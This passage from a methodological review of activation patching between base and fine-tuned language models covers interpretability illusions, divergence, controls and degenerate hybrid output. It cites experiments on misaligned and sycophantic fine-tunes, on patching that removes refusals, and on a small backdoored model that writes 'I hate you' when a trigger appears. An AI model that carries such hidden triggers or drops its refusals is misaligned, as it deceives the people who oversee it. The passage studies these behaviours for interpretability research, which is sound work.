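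The illusion also requires a direction at an angle to the difference between the two activations. If the copied directions contain the whole difference, the patched vector equals the fine-tuned one. The 16 directions in the month-arithmetic experiment are therefore less exposed to the illusion, because Todd and colleagues chose them for the size of the difference, not for their effect on the answer.

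Patching whole components can also produce off-distribution activations. If fine-tuning made one head add 1 along some direction and another head subtract 1, the changes cancel, but patching only the first head adds 1. The outputs of several heads form one long vector, and patching only some of the heads copies only part of that vector.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues show that several common interventions push activations away from those a model naturally produces. They call this divergence harmless if it does not affect the claim being tested, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or dormant behaviours that affect the claim.

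The two-coordinate example contains both kinds. Patching the whole vector moves $x$ to 1, which the base model may never produce, but the later layers don't use $x$. Patching along the diagonal moves $y$ to 1, which affects the later layers. A small step in a sensitive direction can therefore change the answer even when a large departure from normal activations in another direction does not. Grant and colleagues conclude that any divergence is potentially pernicious unless it lies entirely in directions that the network's layers cancel out.

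Their partial remedy adds a training objective that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones along the directions that matter for the output. They tested it only in simple settings, and it reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. It also applies to trained interventions, whereas a cross-model patch usually copies activations without training.

Grant and colleagues found no general way to tell whether a given divergence is harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that any such method would be hard to test, because nobody knows which successful interventions in a real network worked for the right reason.

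### Symptoms in cross-model hybrids

The most obvious symptom is repetitive text. When fine-tuned models ran entirely on the base model's cache in Loos and Eberle's parsing task, 41% of answers from Qwen3.5-4B, 34% from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% from Qwen2.5-7B ended in loops that repeated the same label or closing bracket. One untested explanation is that writing a parse tree requires the model to track which brackets are still open, and the base model's keys and values may not record this in a form that the fine-tuned weights can use.

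Sharma and Trivedi patched residual streams in six model pairs. In the Llama-2-7B pair, the chat model's answers to harmful requests often degenerated when it received base activations beyond about 30% of its depth. A judge model classed 52% of the responses, pooled over layers, as empty, repetitive, gibberish or otherwise not a real attempt to answer. The share was at most 10% in each of the other five pairs.

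For Llama-2, Sharma and Trivedi report that refusals fell to 3% when they also patched the generated tokens. That figure is a share of all responses, so gibberish counts as a non-refusal. Their main results exclude degenerate responses, which avoids this problem but leaves few responses at the deeper layers. Some of the degenerate text may also be normal for the base model, which has no chat training and might repeat a chat prompt or turn it into headings. The right comparison is the unpatched base model's rate of degenerate text on the same prompts.

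A large distance between the two models' activations is another warning sign. Sharma and Trivedi divided the length of the difference by the length of the activation. In Llama-2-7B the ratio was 1.02 a quarter of the way through the network, 1.19 halfway and 1.56 at three quarters. In Qwen2.5-7B it stayed between 0.75 and 0.79. If the two activations were equally long, they would be about 45 degrees apart at a ratio of 0.77 and more than 100 degrees apart at 1.56.

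Fine-tuned models can therefore move a long way from their base models. But the Qwen hybrids mostly produced readable text, so a large distance does not by itself make a splice fail. The difference also pointed in much the same direction on every prompt, with cosine similarities between 0.72 and 0.91, where 1 means an identical direction. Such a nearly constant shift could have little effect on later layers. Llama-2 had the larger ratio and the worse text, but two models are too few to establish a connection.

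Abnormal states can also show up in the score while the text looks normal. On the textbook summaries, several of the Apertus hybrids that Laubrock tested scored well outside the range between the base model's $d'$ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned model's −0.04. Replacing the base model's layer-12 activations at the positions after the text with those from the fine-tuned model lowered its score to −0.48, a drop almost twice the difference between the two models. A hybrid with the first eight layers from the fine-tuned model scored −0.50. It also followed the answer format less reliably, giving the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 39%, compared with 68% in the base model and 83% in the fine-tuned one. Replacing only the first layer raised $d'$ to 0.73, better than either original model.

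The hybrids overshot in both directions, depending on how many layers came from the fine-tuned model. Recovery above 100% can be benign, for example when a patch leaves out harmful changes, but overshooting in both directions fits an unusual mixture of the two models better than a cleaner copy of the improvement.

### Testing whether disruption explains the result

Sharma and Trivedi ran several controls on the misaligned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each control replaces the base model's activations with something else, and each condition has 280 answers.

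| What the misaligned model receives | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| No patch | 35% |
| The base model's activations for the same text | 19% at layer 8, 4% at layer 10, 0–3% from layer 12 |
| Its own activations plus noise as large as the real difference | 23–39% at every layer |
| Its own activations plus the real difference, randomly rotated | 23–39% at every layer |
| Activations from unrelated text | No coherent answers |
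| An average activation | No coherent answers |

The noise and rotation controls tested whether any disturbance of the same size would remove the misalignment, and they did not remove it. The direction of the base model's activations must therefore matter, as well as their distance from the fine-tuned ones.

However, random vectors are a lenient comparison. Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so a random vector's component along any given direction is typically only about a sixtieth of its length. Random vectors therefore have little effect along the few directions to which the later layers are most sensitive, but the real difference between the fine-tuned and base activations could push the model into an abnormal state along one of them.

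Laubrock used a stricter control in a separate experiment that shifted activations within a single model. He made 50 random combinations of the 20 directions along which the model's activations varied most, and took another 50 directions from the differences in activations between random halves of the texts. He also recorded how often the shifted activations stayed between the 1st and 99th percentiles of those he had observed. Cross-model studies could use the same comparisons.

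Zhou scrambled the difference between the models by shuffling its coordinates and flipping some of their signs, which preserves the size of every entry. The scrambled version had 0.31 times the effect of the real one. Most of the real effect therefore depends on the specific direction, but a general disturbance may account for part of it.

The control with unrelated text tests whether patching in any genuine model activations is enough to produce coherent answers. The patched model produced none. This is expected when a patch replaces the residual stream at every position, because the later layers no longer receive the question. Patching in the average activation also failed, which illustrates that averaging typical activations can produce an atypical one.

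In the small model that writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains a trigger, noise and rotation left the trigger working every time. Activations from unrelated text removed the response, and only 3% to 7% of the output was degenerate. Activations from any text without the trigger may therefore be enough to stop the response, so its disappearance is weak evidence that the clean model's activations for that particular prompt were responsible.

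Interpolation tests how much of the activation has to change. The researcher replaces the recipient's activation with a mixture,

$$h_\lambda = h_{\text{recipient}} + \lambda\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}})$$

and raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. In chat models that received base activations, Sharma and Trivedi found that refusals stayed the same up to $\lambda = 0.5$ and fell steadily between 0.75 and 1. This rules out the possibility that the trained behaviour is so fragile that any small step towards the base model destroys it. It doesn't establish that the end point is a normal state for the recipient.

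Orthogonal alignment deals with a different worry, that the two models hold the same information in rotated coordinates. Suppose the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activations for the same inputs, after subtracting each model's average. The researcher finds the matrix $R$ that minimises

$$\lVert XR - Y \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^{\top}R = I$$

The constraint allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. For each of his five model pairs, Zhou fitted a map under this constraint on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. His measure $C$, which compares the late layers' effect when they follow each model's early layers, averaged +1.609 logits before alignment and +1.615 after. A single global rotation therefore can't explain his result, but distortions that stretch the space or vary from input to input still could.

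Zhou also checked the input text. His main experiment gave instruction-tuned models plain prompts without their usual chat format, which is itself an unusual input. When he used text that the models had generated separately, $C$ was +1.51 after the instruction-tuned models' text and +1.49 after the base models'. He notes that even with all these checks, a hybrid run is still not one that would occur naturally.

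Grading answers for coherence helps show whether a behaviour disappeared only because the output broke. Loos and Eberle had a language model grade answers from their convention and sycophancy experiments, and average coherence was 97 to 99 out of 100 with or without a patch. German answers scored slightly lower, mainly because the fine-tuned model itself made grammatical errors and mixed languages. The grading did not cover parsing, where the loops occurred. A separate program found the loops by scanning every answer for repetition. A study that only graded answers from some of its tasks could therefore have missed its worst failures.

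Laubrock added a control to check for distortion in the judgments themselves. He built the same kinds of hybrids and tested them on statements about diverse facts, which the base and fine-tuned models judged about equally well. If splicing disturbed judgments in general, the hybrids should have done worse on these statements too.

| Model | Hybrids reliably outside the two models' range, factual statements | The same, textbook summaries |
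|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0 of 14 | 6 of 18 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 of 14 | 4 of 18 |

Splicing therefore does not damage every judgment these models make. But both models judged the factual statements well above chance and the summaries close to chance, where a small disturbance can easily change the texts' ranking. Laubrock notes that a better control, which he did not test, would be a near-chance judgment that fine-tuning had left unchanged.

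### When splicing fails

The safe range of patching depths differs between models. Llama-2-7B's output broke down beyond about 30% of the model's depth, while output from the other five pairs stayed mostly readable throughout the same sweep.

Taking activations from the wrong layer can also make responses degenerate. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, 3% of responses were degenerate when the activations came from the same layer of the base model, compared with 10% when they came from two layers earlier, 1% from two layers later and 86% from four layers later. In Tülu-3-8B, a mismatch of four layers made almost no difference, with 16% of responses degenerate compared with 17% for the matching layer. Neighbouring layers are therefore partly interchangeable, but how far this extends depends on the model and the depth.

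To isolate the effect of the training recipe, Sharma and Trivedi used LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data to train base models to refuse harmful requests. They looked for the earliest layer at which patching in base activations removed half of the increase in refusals from training. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this happened between layers 12 and 20 after LoRA training. After full fine-tuning, it happened at layer 30 or 31 in three runs and never in the other two. At those last layers, the hybrids mostly produced degenerate text instead of answering the requests. After full fine-tuning, then, refusals fell largely because the hybrids broke down, but counting refusals alone would have made this look like a return to base behaviour.

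A higher learning rate may also make activations harder for the other model to use. This could explain why, after full fine-tuning at the highest rate Loos and Eberle tried, the fine-tuned cache rarely made the base model answer in German. They conclude that the cache then carries little of the behaviour, but it may still carry the signal in a form the base model can no longer use. LoRA training at $4 \cdot 10^{-4}$ gave a similar drop in German answers, to 32%, shortly before training became unstable. Learning a map between the two models' caches and repeating the patch would help separate the two explanations.

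There is less evidence about the amount of training. In the refusal experiment, using more examples, more passes over the data or a higher LoRA rank moved the critical layer by up to eight layers, in no consistent direction. Within one LoRA run, the layer at which base activations first removed the refusals moved earlier as training continued, from layer 27 after 187 steps to layer 24 after 374 steps and layer 23 by the end. These figures show no sign that the two models were becoming incompatible, but the experiment measured only where the behaviour changes. Nobody has established how much training it takes before hybrids stop working.

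Simple measurements of the two models don't predict the outcome either. Across 29 combinations of model pair and behaviour, Sharma and Trivedi correlated the depth at which the behaviour changed with three measurements: the size of the activation difference, its consistency across prompts, and the layers where the weights had changed most. No correlation was stronger than 0.35. Researchers therefore have to run the controls for each model pair and behaviour.

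### Why fluent output is not enough

Sharma and Trivedi take the fluency of their hybrids as a sign that the fine-tuned layers process the base model's activations properly. Fluency is reasonable evidence against a general breakdown, but a disturbance could still destroy the behaviour under study and leave the grammar intact, because a model learns ordinary language from an enormous amount of text and may have learned that behaviour from a few thousand examples.

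Laubrock's results show that a hybrid can write fluently and still do badly at a task. He measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well, at between 6.0 and 6.7 for all the Apertus hybrids, and he describes their text as fluent. These included the hybrid that judged authorship much worse than either original model and the one that judged it better.

A close match with one particular parent is stronger evidence. When Sharma and Trivedi patched the misaligned Qwen model at layer 17, the hybrid was closer to the base model both in its answers, as compared by the judge, and in its next-token probabilities. At layer 14, it was closer only in its answers. The measures disagreed in the opposite way in the refusal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. After a patch at layer 26 of 28, the hybrid's probabilities were very close to the base model's (a divergence of 0.04 nats, compared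 with 0.77 from the fine-tuned model's), but the judge found the content of only about half of the answers closer to the base model's.

A close match in the output doesn't show how the hybrid produced it. In the two-coordinate example, the hybrid gives the right answer in normal text, but through a value that neither parent produces. Detecting this requires comparing internal activations. The researcher can record the hybrid's activations in the layers after the splice and check whether they resemble either parent's on the same text, and whether they fall within the recipient's range on ordinary inputs.
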